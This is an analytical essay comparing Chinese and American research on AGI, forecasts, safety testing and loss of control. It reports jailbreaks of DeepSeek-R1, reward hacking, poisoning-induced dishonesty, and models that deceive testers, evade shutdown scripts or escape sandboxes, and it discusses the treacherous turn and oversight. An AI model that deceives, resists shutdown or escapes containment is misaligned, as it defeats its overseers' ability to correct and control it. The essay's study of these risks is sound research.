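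### How the alternatives are meant to work

Brain-inspired AI starts from the fact that the brain needs much less energy and far fewer examples than machines do for the same tasks. Hannas and Chang, in *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*, describe a literal kind of imitation, in which researchers work out what real neurons compute and reproduce it. An ordinary artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes on a number. A spiking neuron, the kind Zeng Yi builds with, accumulates charge from incoming pulses, leaks some of it over time, and fires its own pulse only when the charge passes a threshold. The timing of the pulses carries information, and a silent neuron uses very little power on a suitable chip.

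Language models learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each connection in the network contributed to an error and then adjusts them all. Xu Bo, who directs the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and the neuroscientist Pu Muming also want to improve or replace this method with rules from biology. One such rule strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one. Others control how easily a stored memory can change, which might let a network learn something new without losing what it has already learned. They hope connectomics, which maps the brain's wiring, and brain-computer interfaces, which read its signals, will help.

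Nobody knows which features of the brain produce intelligence and which are accidents of biology. The label "brain-inspired" is also broad. Hannas and colleagues credit brain-inspired research with AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at the board game Go, because it combined a layered network with learning from rewards. By that standard language models are also brain-inspired, so the label doesn't distinguish the two approaches.

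Research on embodied AI addresses grounding and causation directly. An embodied agent acts, sees what happens and adjusts, so it can run the umbrella test itself. In 2024 Beijing's Haidian district, home to more than 1,300 AI companies, issued a three-year plan for such work, including humanoid robots. The method is slow because a physical robot can run only a limited number of trials a day, and a simulated robot learns only the physics that its programmers thought to include.

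Zhu wants a system that learns from few examples and handles open-ended work, an approach he calls "small data, big task". The phrase reverses "big data, small task", which Hannas and colleagues explain as the design of language models, which use vast amounts of text for the simple job of predicting the next word. Zhu has long used the example of city crows that let passing cars crack their nuts and collect the pieces when the traffic stops. The crows managed this without thousands of labelled demonstrations because they already understood something about hard objects, heavy wheels and their own hunger, and Zhu would build comparable knowledge and values into a machine. The example is attractive but a little unfair, since the crow's abilities evolved over millions of years and people would have to build the equivalent into the machine.

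### Five Chinese positions and their American counterparts

The 2025 CSET study accurately presents China's leading scientists as highly sceptical that language models can reach AGI by themselves, but it groups together people who disagree about what should follow.

Zhu is the most hostile to language models as a route to AGI, and compared China's progress on them to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. His nearest American counterpart is probably Gary Marcus, who also thinks the missing pieces need explicit structure and won't emerge from more training. Shen Xiangyang, a former Microsoft executive now at Peking University, supports a view he attributes to Marcus, that ChatGPT's technical approach will never lead to real intelligence.

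Zeng is nearly as firm, for different reasons. He believes people can build AI that is "truly meaningful and beneficial to humans" only by copying the brain's structure and the workings of evolution. This is partly a claim about which AI would be good to have, so a capable language model wouldn't refute it. Jeff Hawkins, the American inventor who moved from handheld computers to brain theory, similarly believes that AI should be modeled on the brain.

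Huang Tiejun, a former director of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, sees three routes to AGI: models built on big data, embodied models, and brain emulation. He expects scaling to keep working but thinks AGI will need all three routes together. Yann LeCun, until recently Meta's chief AI scientist, shares Huang's view that a system must learn from a stream of sensory experience, but criticizes language models much more harshly.

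Zhang wants to combine language models with explicit knowledge, such as the laws of physics and databases of linked facts. Ben Goertzel similarly calls language models a promising component of AGI but not the whole of it.

Tang Jie of Tsinghua is hardly a sceptic. He founded Zhipu, a company that builds language models, and has said that scaling "still has a long way to go". He also says that scaling guarantees nothing, that human-level AI must be "embodied in the world", and that the brain might offer useful hints. Many people at American AI companies would agree.

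Only two of the five reject language models as a route to AGI. The other three propose adding to them, which is roughly what developers in both countries have been doing.

### What CSET counted

Hannas and Chang, with various co-authors, have produced three CSET studies that try to measure how seriously China pursues these routes.

| Study | How the analysts searched | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
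| 2022 | Chinese online sources, published research and keyword searches of journal databases | Profiles of about 30 organisations |
| 2023 | Chinese and English keywords for a dozen topics, then searches by author, institute and funder | 850 papers from 2018 to 2022, with more than 2,000 authors |
| 2025 | Terms for AGI combined with terms for language models, for papers from 2021 onwards | 78 papers found, 63 kept, 24 highlighted |

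The 2022 profiles depended on what the analysts already knew to look for. By their own account, their work had missed Wuhan University until 2021, when they found that it ranked second in China for AI papers in the journals they searched and had ranked first in 2015.

CSET's 2023 study was more systematic. For part of the selection, the analysts gave a paper two points if their expert thought it significant and one point each for a good journal, a national funder, high citations and many downloads. They classed a paper with three points as "interesting" and searched for other work by its authors. They concluded that China's claim to be working towards AGI is genuine.

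The 850 papers show that many capable people in China work on memory, reasoning, perception and brain-like hardware, and the study helps identify them. But readers can't tell from a paper on machine vision whether its author is pursuing AGI or a narrower goal, such as a better camera. Only 61 papers discussed AGI without tackling a narrower problem. The analysts deliberately excluded thousands of routine papers, so the total can't show what share of Chinese research points towards AGI. They admit that outsiders can't reproduce the expert's choices. They also didn't compare China with other countries, and a similar search of American papers might well have found more.

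Five Beijing institutions almost certainly account for less than the 70 percent of papers that CSET reports. CSET's figure of 587 papers is the sum of the five institutions' separate counts, so a paper by authors from two of them is counted twice, and the five work closely together.

The 2025 study is the weakest as evidence, though its quotations are valuable. Hannas and colleagues found 35 papers in CSET's collection and 43 more on the web, and rejected 15 as off topic. An expert then highlighted 24 that address problems standing between language models and AGI. Some do support the thesis, such as a paper by Zhu and a colleague on the pieces that language models lack. Others try to improve language models, for instance by fine-tuning them more efficiently or steering the text they produce. Such work is weak evidence that the researchers have given up on the technology. Tang co-wrote one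 of these papers with Yang Zhilin, who later founded Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese language-model company.

### Does the United States rely on a single approach?

Hannas and colleagues use this evidence to warn of an American "monoculture". Companies that have invested in language models dominate the debate and have made it harder for American academics to pursue anything else. François Chollet, then at Google, complained that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". If language models do not lead to AGI, the United States will have few alternatives, while China will already have state-backed ones under way. Hannas and colleagues compare this to solar panels, where early decisions by the Chinese government led to China making at least 75 percent of the world's supply. They recommend that the US government fund other routes to AGI and watch Chinese research more closely.

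The best reply comes from the same team. Hannas and colleagues wrote in 2022 that data-hungry, compute-intensive methods were the main focus of resources and attention in China, as they were globally. They report, using figures they call incomplete, that China's national science foundation granted $8.1 million for brain-related AI in 2018 and $5.6 million in 2019, excluding two unusually large awards worth about $13 million. By comparison, venture capitalists put more than $36 billion into generative AI in 2023. The Chinese effort also includes larger items, such as a brain-intelligence park in Shanghai that, according to Hannas and Chang, has a budget of $1.5 billion and a promise of $2.85 billion more, though an announced budget may not all be spent on research.

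The argument also assumes that a monoculture can't change from within, but American developers moved from enlarging models to training them to reason in about a year, without a rival national programme to copy. Maximilian Riesenhuber, one of the study's four authors, is a neuroscientist and co-director of a centre for neuroengineering. More public money for brain-inspired AI would benefit his field, though that doesn't make him wrong. Some public funding for less popular approaches is sensible insurance while the problem of forgetting remains unsolved, and would be even if China had no such programme. RAND's *Hedging Our Bets, Revisited* has since examined the same question using a dataset of AI developer firms.

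### What researchers expect

AI Impacts, an American research group, has repeatedly asked people who publish at the main machine-learning conferences when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In its 2016 survey, the combined forecast was 30 years for respondents from Asia and 74 for those from North America. For China and the United States alone, the medians were 28 and 76 years. Hannas and colleagues treat the gap as a sign that Chinese scientists are more optimistic about AGI. But the survey grouped people by where they took their first degree, so a Peking University graduate working in California counted toward the Asian figure. The data are also ten years old and predate every system in this dispute.

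CSET surveyed researchers in China in 2020, and 74 percent said that brain-inspired AI would lead to AGI. The share was 83 percent among specialists in brain-inspired AI, who would be expected to favor their own approach. General AI researchers split evenly between those who expected AGI in five to ten years and those who thought it would take longer, while most of the brain-inspired AI specialists thought it would take longer. Hannas and colleagues concede that the results are indeterminate, and the survey predates ChatGPT.

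The later AI Impacts surveys show how unstable such answers are. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years closer, from 2164 to 2116. These two events ought to arrive at about the same time, because a machine that is better and cheaper at every task could do every job. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap to full automation also requiring economic deployment, but respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. More likely, many respondents hadn't thought hard about either date. Sarma and colleagues also note that rewording a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

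Their review, which three language models drafted under human direction, also covers prediction markets and forecasting models based on computing power. The central estimates from both fall in the 2030s. They think the shift towards earlier dates is more credible because it appears across independent methods. This seems too generous, since forecasters read one another's work and all saw ChatGPT's release. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation concerned with AI risk, similarly found in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that all five groups of experts it examined had moved their estimates earlier and that none was especially reliable.

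Sarma and colleagues are more convincing when they advise governments to prepare for several possible dates and decide in advance what would change their plans. They suggest two triggers: AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that automates more than half of AI research.

### The November 2026 forecasts

The American debate now centres on the second of those triggers, AI that can do AI research. A language model that could do this might lead to AGI without being AGI itself, by discovering what its successors need, perhaps including a way to prevent forgetting. Zhu's and Zeng's objections would then matter much less.

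Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises the results that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published in November 2026 after 11 weeks inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The company's internal test scores began to rise about twice as fast around October 2025. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause and attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

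The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the "AI 2027" scenario, then brought its forecasts forward sharply. Mowshowitz quotes the main ones in *Quickly, There's No Time*. All the authors now think that an AI able to take over AI research will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. One of them, Eli Lifland, had previously expected such an AI around 2030. The authors also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

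The AI Futures Project has often revised its forecasts. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace of events at 70 to 90 percent of that in "AI 2027". Revising forecasts as evidence arrives is reasonable, but a plan can't safely depend on any one estimate when the estimates move by years within months.

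The latest revision relies heavily on evidence that few people can see. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic removed the most important data from the public version of METR's report. METR also depends on the company's cooperation for access. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. Even if the doubling is real, the 2027 forecast holds only if the speed-up keeps growing. The speed-up could level off if people are still needed to choose which ideas to pursue, a skill forecasters call research taste.

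Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers the best evidence for caution. Forecasters often measure progress by how long a person would need to do the tasks an AI can complete. Internal data from OpenAI and Google show that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed with 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasters had projected. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't released the same detail, so he and METR are largely describing different companies and could both be right. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger very seriously, puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half. His estimate seems more defensible than "probably", but the difference is too small to justify a different policy.

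Yang and An, writing in Yicai Global, report researchers' view that trying to predict the exact timing of a technological singularity, the point at which machine progress runs beyond human control or understanding, has "little scientific value". They don't say that the American dates are too early. The more urgent tasks they list include continually updating safety tests and building better models of how computing power will grow. Forecasters use such models as one of their main tools for dating AGI.

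## Safety and security as research fields

Researchers in both countries already test AI models for danger, regardless of when they expect AGI. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so English readers often can't tell from a Chinese paper's title which kind of danger it is about.

### Translating *anquan*

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) uses "safety/security" where the Chinese could mean either. Jeffrey Ding does the same in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, his ChinAI translation of the CAICT report.

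Translating the Chinese word *anquan* as "safety/security" is clumsy, but picking one word can change what a document seems to require. In April 2026 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published its priorities for the year. The English list in *AI Safety in China* switches between "security" and "safety", and one item is "agent safety". An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks with little supervision. The item could refer to either of two requirements, and a company could meet one without meeting the other. Agent security would mean protecting agents from outsiders, for example by screening plugins for malicious code, while agent safety would mean protecting people from agents, perhaps by making an agent ask before it deletes files.

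The item probably means both safety and security. A few weeks earlier, China's cybersecurity emergency team had warned about OpenClaw, a popular agent. According to AI Safety in China, the warning covered malicious plugins and instructions hidden in web pages, which are security problems. It also covered agents that misread what the user wants, which can happen without an attacker.

The word order of an organization's English name can also mislead. China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes calls itself the China AI Safety and Development Association in English. Singer and colleagues also give its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, which literally means "China AI Development and *Anquan* Research Network". The English name reverses the Chinese order by putting safety before development, which suggests a stronger emphasis on safety than the Chinese name does.

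### Four meanings of AI safety

Even in English, "AI safety" can mean at least four things. One is reliability, whether a system works properly for ordinary users. ChinAI reports that all fifteen models CAICT tested for hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) had rates above 10 percent. Such errors matter a great deal to a hospital but have little to do with AGI.

Chinese regulators treat control over what a model may generate as part of *anquan*. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a national standard for generative AI, in effect since November 2025, that includes content control in *anquan*.

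Strict content control doesn't guarantee protection against misuse and attack. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that the China Media Project's staff easily got DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model, to give accurate instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives. They used jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. One jailbreak that OpenAI had blocked long before still worked on an Alibaba model. Tests by a few people trying prompts by hand aren't enough to rank the two countries, but AI Safety in China reports that a Chinese state-affiliated think tank also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

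Alignment of highly capable systems concerns what the system itself is trying to do. Colville retells the standard example in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The agent learned to outscore human players by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same three targets, without finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking. Alibaba's Qwen team, in a June 2026 paper that Colville quotes, calls it "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". A more capable system could do real damage by exploiting its objective in the same way.

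Companies often handle several kinds of safety work together. According to AI Safety in China, a 2025 Alibaba report covered alignment, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and content screening. Whether the claim that China takes AI safety seriously is true can therefore depend on what "safety" means.

### How many papers

The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project. Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* gives these figures for 2019 to 2024:

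| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | 11,829 | 6,772 |
| Share of world total | 21% | 12% |
| Growth over the period | 66% | 365% |
| Citations per article | 48.1 | 35.5 |
| Highly cited articles | 1,643 | 916 |

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) trained a machine-learning model to pick out safety articles from a huge academic database. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* says that the definition is very broad, that the model makes some mistakes, and that the count omits articles published only in Chinese. The omission must lower China's total, though these data don't show by how much. An article with authors in the United States and China counts for both countries.

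China's fast growth in safety research began from a low base. Safety made up 5 percent of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 and 1 percent of Chinese ones, according to an ETO count reported in Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*.

American authors contributed to 58 percent of highly cited safety articles in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research*, 44 percent in the next release and 30 percent in the latest. These figures are weak evidence of a trend. The periods they cover overlap heavily, so a change in ETO's data or method probably explains much of the fall. The ranking, with the United States first and China second, is more reliable than any of the percentages.

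Concordia counts a much narrower set of papers, those on the safety of frontier models or of AI used in science that have a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. Its spring 2024 report found nearly 15 a month over the previous six months, up from an average of six over the seven months before that. The 2025 edition, summarised in ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다*, reported a rise from 11 a month to 26 within a year, and three times as many research groups. The 11 is lower than the earlier 15 probably because it is an average that includes the slower months of 2023.

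In the next edition, published in July 2026, Concordia counted 57 papers for April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Single months can be unusual, but the direction is clear. ETO's Chinese total averages about 94 articles a month, even though it covers a period when the field was much smaller, so most of what ETO counts as Chinese safety research would not meet Concordia's standard.

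There is less evidence on which safety topics researchers study. Concordia sorts its papers into categories based partly on Dan Hendrycks's work, and alignment was the largest category in 2024. Concordia counted few papers on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, partly because it leaves out the smaller models used in much of that research. By the 2025 edition, Chinese researchers were actively studying interpretability, the alignment of superhuman systems and the detection of deception. ETO treats safety as one field, so its figures can't show whether American researchers study a different mix of topics.

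### The leading groups

Concordia identified China's leading groups by looking at the last two or three names on each paper, who are usually the senior researchers. A group qualified if one of those people had at least three papers in about a year. Eleven groups qualified in 2024, down from 13 because Concordia had raised the threshold. They included teams at Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities, Shanghai AI Laboratory, ByteDance and Microsoft Research Asia. The national labels are imprecise, since ByteDance's researchers in the United States did the work that put it on the list.

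Zeng Yi's group in Beijing is another important group. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), its set of frontier risk tests, was published under the names of five organisations, and Zeng lists himself under all five. Counting Chinese institutions can therefore overstate the number of separate teams.

In the United States, Carnegie Mellon published the most safety articles in ETO's count (646), followed by MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Tsinghua published 588 and had more highly cited articles than any American institution. But ETO's ranking is a poor guide to work on highly capable systems. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among its top ten companies, although both have published some of the best-known research on deceptive models.

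In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a February 2026 study from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues tested 13 models, eight Chinese and five American. For cyberattacks, they first gave the models puzzles in which the goal is to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. They also built 32 simulated environments for whole attacks. The models solved the easy and medium puzzles but failed those that needed long planning, and they rarely recovered from a mistake.

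That limit no longer held by July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a closed test environment and into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

The results on deception may hold up better. Liu and colleagues found that training a model on data with 1 to 5 percent bad examples was enough to make it dishonest on unrelated subjects. They also studied agents that save their own notes and build their own tools. Some of these agents picked up unsafe habits, and reminding them to be safe gave only superficial protection. In another experiment, however, extra training reduced one model's influence on another's opinions by up to 62 percent. The 13 models do not include the laboratory's own InternLM models, which it knows best.

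*Fortress* (2025), from the American company Scale AI, examines misuse. Experts wrote more than 1,010 prompts that seek dangerous help from a model, on subjects such as chemical weapons, terrorism and fraud, and paired each with a similar but innocent request. Other language models grade the answers against a checklist written for each prompt. Every model gets one score for harmful answers and another for refusing innocent requests, so a model that refuses everything does terribly on the second score despite a perfect first one. This is better than counting refusals alone. But *Fortress* tests only how a model answers requests, so it couldn't detect the kind of dishonesty that Liu and colleagues found.

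### Whose values

Much Chinese research on "value alignment" would look familiar to an American. Concordia's 2024 survey describes Tsinghua researchers who argue that an agent should fit human intentions, its surroundings and its own limits of time and money. A Fudan team worked on agents that adapt to social norms. FLAMES, a test from Shanghai AI Laboratory, adds Chinese values such as harmony to the usual checks for harmful answers, and a test can reflect a culture in this way without enforcing a government's opinions.

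The national standard requires models to respect "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list. According to China Media Project, a body central to drafting the standard helped write sample questions that spell out what would violate these values. The questions test whether a model treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible forms of "terrorism and extremism". *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from the advocacy group Human Rights in China, cites a study that found that China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. Both organisations are critics of Beijing, but the sample questions are publicly available.

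American authors have no official list of values and tend to treat the choice as an open problem. Many American researchers helped to write Bengio and colleagues' definition of misalignment, which leaves that choice open. In practice, the developer usually decides. For its "constitutional AI", Anthropic writes down principles and trains the model to judge its own answers by them. Researchers at Microsoft Research Asia have tried to improve on this method with a library of safety guidelines. Scale AI used American and international law to decide what counts as harmful, which works well for bomb-making but gives little guidance on contested political questions.

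A defender of the Chinese rules could argue that a model has to be given somebody's values, and that a government has a better claim to choose them than a company does. The argument has some merit, since Anthropic is not elected. But a question that treats human rights advocacy as a threat protects a government from criticism rather than expressing what a society values. American users can also switch to a model with other principles, while a Chinese company can't offer the public a chatbot that ignores the official list.

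### The Shanghai framework and what the monitoring found

The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia, is the most developed Chinese method for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. It sorts risks by their source: malicious users, models that undermine human control, operating errors, and a poor fit between AI and existing institutions. Developers then test for specific dangers, including whether a model can help with biological weapons or copy itself.

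"Red lines" mark unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines" are early warnings. A model in the green zone can be released with standard precautions, one in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards, and one in the red zone should not be released. In the first round of tests, in 2025, every model was in the green or yellow zone.

The yellow zone relies on measures such as checking users' identities and filtering their requests. These fail for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and most leading Chinese models are open-weight. In November 2026 Concordia and Z.AI, the company Tang Jie founded as Zhipu, published a companion to deal with this, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. They tell developers to assess the most dangerous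 version that a skilled and well-funded group could make. They also recommend removing hazardous material before training, because nobody can reactivate knowledge a model never had, although someone could still supply it later.

The companion sets no numerical limits. It asks developers to weigh where a model will run, who might abuse it and what it can do against society's ability to cope, so the same model may be acceptable in one society and not in another. This makes sense for a product sold in one country, but a downloadable model reaches every country at once. The least prepared society should therefore arguably set the limit, a point the companion omits. It also leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That is debatable, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that starts to misbehave. Z.AI releases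 such models, so it has an obvious interest in the answer. To its credit, it let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first and published the weights only after safety evaluations.

Concordia also runs its own tests of models from both countries, which is useful because Chinese companies publish so little about safety. The research firm SemiAnalysis found specific safety results for only 31 of the 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021, according to *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* in The Indian Express. The article gave no comparable figure for American companies.

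Concordia's platform combines test results into a risk index for each type of danger. An earlier summary, *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, reported that the highest index had risen in a year by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks and 50 percent for loss of control. The indices for GPT and Claude models stayed low, while those for DeepSeek and Qwen models rose and then fell in some areas.

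The 2026 results are more worrying. In May, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of the platform in July, so changes in the tests may explain part of the increase.

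## Loss of human control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Concordia's index of this danger is new, but the worry is older than language models. Its modern form owes most to Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, and the argument has roughly five premises:

1. AI will exceed human ability.
2. Its goals may differ from ours.
3. Almost any goal gives it reasons to resist shutdown and gain resources.
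4. Human oversight may fail.
5. The result could be catastrophic, even fatal to humanity.

How worrying this argument is depends on how likely each premise is. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, assessed a six-premise version in 2021, covering the years to 2070. He gave the premises probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, each assuming the earlier ones hold, and the product is about 5 percent. He later raised his total to more than 10 percent. Mild disagreement about each premise can change the total a lot. Someone who puts all six premises at 80 percent gets 26 percent, while someone who puts them all at 65 percent gets less than 8.

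### Ability and goals

Russell compares humanity's future position with that of gorillas, which survive only if a more intelligent species lets them. The comparison assumes that intelligence brings power. The first premise is easiest to dispute on this point, because many intelligent people have little power, and a machine needs permissions, money and equipment to do much in the world. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as normal technology, think people can keep control over how much power they give it.

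Dan Hendrycks gives probably the best reply in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), where he argues that companies and armies will hand decisions to AI because they would otherwise lose to rivals that do. On this account, AI never has to seize power. The argument is convincing for software or financial trading, but less so for nuclear weapons, where governments have reasons to accept slower decisions to keep people in charge.

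Russell illustrates the second premise with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and starved. He argues that any goal people write down leaves out something they care about, and that a powerful system will sacrifice whatever they left out. Critics answer that this describes older programs, like the one that circled a lagoon for points in the boat-racing game. They argue that a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so if someone asked it to make people smile, it would not interpret that as a request to stimulate their facial muscles.

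But a model can understand what people want without acting on it, just as a fraudster can understand his victims. Training also rewards answers that graders like, and graders sometimes like false ones. CAICT's governance report of January 2026, which Jeffrey Ding partly translated, collects tests in which models deceived or threatened the people testing them, or behaved better when they could tell they were being tested. The testers designed many of these situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the results are little guide to how often it happens in ordinary use. Still, the premise is only a claim about what may happen, and there is now evidence for it.

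### Shutdown and resources

In 2019 Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the urge to survive and dominate comes from evolution, which machines haven't been through. Russell replies that a robot without this urge would still have a reason to stay switched on, even if its only goal were to fetch coffee, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Alexander Turner and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into theorems in 2021. In the simplest case, an agent can switch off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among n others. If each outcome is equally likely to be the best one for a randomly chosen goal, staying on is best for n/(n + 1) of goals, or 90 percent when n is 9.

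But nobody trains an AI on a random goal, and the theorems describe perfect planners, which language models are not. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the same question in 2024 and found that random goals do favour keeping options open and preserving the goals themselves, but found no similar tendency to favour gathering resources. This is a serious problem for the second half of the premise.

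Russell's own remedy is to make the machine unsure of what people want. In the off-switch game, which he devised with colleagues at Berkeley, a robot has a plan worth U to its owner, but the robot doesn't know U. It can go ahead, switch itself off (worth 0), or let the owner decide. A sensible owner stops every plan with a negative U, so letting the owner decide is worth

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

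where E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The right-hand side is the better of the robot's other two choices, so deferring is never worse. Suppose the plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance of costing 10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and deferring is worth 6.

The robot loses this reason to defer if it becomes certain that it is right, or if it thinks the owner makes too many mistakes (more than 40 percent of the time in this example). The proof is also about an ideal robot, and doesn't show how to train a language model to resemble one.

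It is therefore more defensible to say that, unless its developers prevent it, an AI that plans far ahead will have some reason to resist shutdown under many goals, rather than under "almost any goal." In an experiment included in CAICT's report, some models got around a shutdown script, though one of them did so in only a small share of runs.

### Oversight and the scale of the harm

The best answer to the fourth premise comes from engineers who assume that an AI may be hostile and try to make it harmless anyway. They limit its access, record what it does and have other AI systems check its work. To cause harm, a hostile system would have to get past all of these safeguards without the people running it noticing.

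Bostrom's reply is what he called the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and stops when it no longer has to. Good test results can't rule this out if the AI can tell when it is being tested. Safeguards also fail for more ordinary reasons. In the summer of 2026, systems from both countries escaped closed test environments. Besides the OpenAI agents, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a British government sandbox, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. These incidents are good evidence that containment can fail, but not that anyone was unable to switch the systems off.

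Even a real loss of control need not be a catastrophe. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, treats loss of control as a matter of degree. If an agent deletes the wrong files for an afternoon, its owner has lost control of it but can recover. Sceptics of the fifth premise add that small failures would give governments time to react before a large one. People who expect extinction reply that a very capable system wouldn't reveal itself through a small failure first. That is possible but hard to refute, and the fifth premise has the least evidence behind it.

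### The 2021 article

*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is a full Chinese version of the argument, published in the Chinese Academy of Engineering's journal as part of an Academy project on AI security. Its seven authors include Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, a computer scientist who had lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018.

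They name three sources of risk. The first is that people can't interpret the models. A doctor who doesn't know which factors a diagnostic system considered can't fully trust it, even if it is usually right. The second is unreliable algorithms and hardware. Their examples are a European rocket that failed because its hardware couldn't store a large enough number, and a stock-market crash that began with a mistaken assumption in a program. The third is "uncontrollability over autonomous consciousness". They imagine an AI that designs the rules of its own evolution, improves itself far beyond human understanding and becomes conscious along the way.

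Liu and colleagues then propose assessing the risk by ability, motivation and behaviour. For ability, they use roboticist Hans Moravec's image of human tasks as a landscape and computers' abilities as a rising sea. The critical point comes when the water reaches AI design. On motivation, they see no cause for worry while an AI is weak, but say nobody can be sure it will keep obeying once it is conscious and surpasses people in everything.

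Liu and colleagues compare people and AGI to an employer and an employee with different interests, but this employee can work out a different strategy for each situation. Good behaviour in early tests therefore can't show that the system will be reliable later. This is the main objection to trusting oversight, and Liu and colleagues published it in a Chinese engineering journal before ChatGPT was released.

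They also wrote that China lagged behind the international frontier in this research because its universities and companies cared more about developing AI than about making AGI secure. This was probably fair in 2021, but it is less so now that Chinese researchers publish more safety papers.

The proposed remedies are weaker than the diagnosis. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a largely sympathetic essay, criticizes the article for calling evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to give AGI human values and then, a paragraph later, making the task sound close to impossible. Liu and colleagues also contradict themselves by wanting AGI to learn how to learn but concluding that it should serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative.

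Much of the framework in Liu and colleagues' article comes from Bostrom, including the treacherous turn and four ways of giving an AI safe motives. The article is therefore better evidence that his argument had reached Beijing than that Chinese scientists had arrived at it independently. It differs importantly from Russell's version, though, in tying the danger to consciousness, which Russell's coffee robot doesn't have. Logogram points out that Liu and colleagues use "consciousness" loosely, sometimes for something close to scheming and sometimes for the ability to learn from few examples. Even so, Chinese writing, including official frameworks, has continued to link loss of control to machine self-awareness.

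### What individual scientists have said

Zeng Yi, one of the most outspoken scholars on the subject, told the United Nations Security Council in 2023 that AI could exploit human weaknesses, and that people had given a future superintelligence no practical reason to protect them. His slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI* list as a long-term risk that an AI able to evolve by itself might learn to use human limitations to reach its goals. He thinks machine intelligence that only seems intelligent may also be very risky. He hopes people will move on from preventing risks to living in symbiosis with machines.

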